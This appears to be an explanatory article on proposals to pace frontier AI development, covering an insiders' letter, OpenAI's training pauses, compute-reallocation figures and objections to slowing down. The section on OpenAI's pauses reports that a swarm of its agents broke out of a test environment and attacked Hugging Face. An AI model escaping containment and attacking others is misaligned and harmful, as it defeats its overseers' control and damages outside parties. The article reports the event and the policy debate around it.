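On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The world currently lacks such tools, according to the letter (Fortune, 2026). The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open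 Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The proposal could gain time later, but only if governments have the tools ready before they need them.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has shown that a company can stop some of its work. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued, and most training runs on its strongest class of models during the pause tested safety and security improvements.

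OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems again in the autumn. It had restarted by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg (2026). It also cancelled one version of its Astra model over safety concerns and released a new one nearly two months later. These delays gave OpenAI time to fix specific problems, but they lasted weeks, while Amodei wants a year or more.

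OpenAI's data also show that a narrow restriction may do little to slow research overall. On 7 August the company tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The other models had been using about three times as much, so their increase offset roughly 85% of the decline, and total use fell by about 2%.

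Moving work to weaker models may still make it safer, and using chips for experiments on an older model probably advances the frontier less than using them to train the newest one. But researchers can later apply methods from those experiments to the newest model. A restriction on one model therefore gains less time than the size of the restriction suggests. OpenAI argues that discussions about the pace of progress should cover what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up.

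They could use it for alignment research, much as OpenAI planned to give its Superalignment team a fixed share of its chips. This would slow capability work and speed up alignment work. The extra chips would help most with failures that take days of training to study. They would help less with the final safety judgements, which are limited by a shortage of people who can make them well.

### Objections to slowing down

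Some researchers think a slowdown would be unnecessary. According to To Vima, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence. If he is right, language models may never be good enough to do the hardest alignment research, but people would have much longer to do it themselves. METR's findings at Anthropic make it risky to rely on his view. They don't refute it, since AI systems can speed up research a great deal without matching human intelligence.

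Delay could also be harmful. Pachocki considers the need to build defences the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but Kahn criticises this reasoning as circular. The argument has some force if careless developers or criminals will soon have dangerous AI anyway. But it would favour using new models for defence first, and it doesn't require every company to advance as fast as possible. Pachocki himself wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

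The more common objection is that a slowdown can't work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), any lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, which might be less careful.

Governments haven't solved this problem for the companies. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States makes an agreement harder to reach, since he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

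The leading American companies could still gain some time by slowing down together, even without China. The amount depends on their lead. If they are six months ahead of everyone else and stop completely, the others could catch up in about six months. To gain one or two years, they would need a lead that long or an agreement that their closest competitors also accept.
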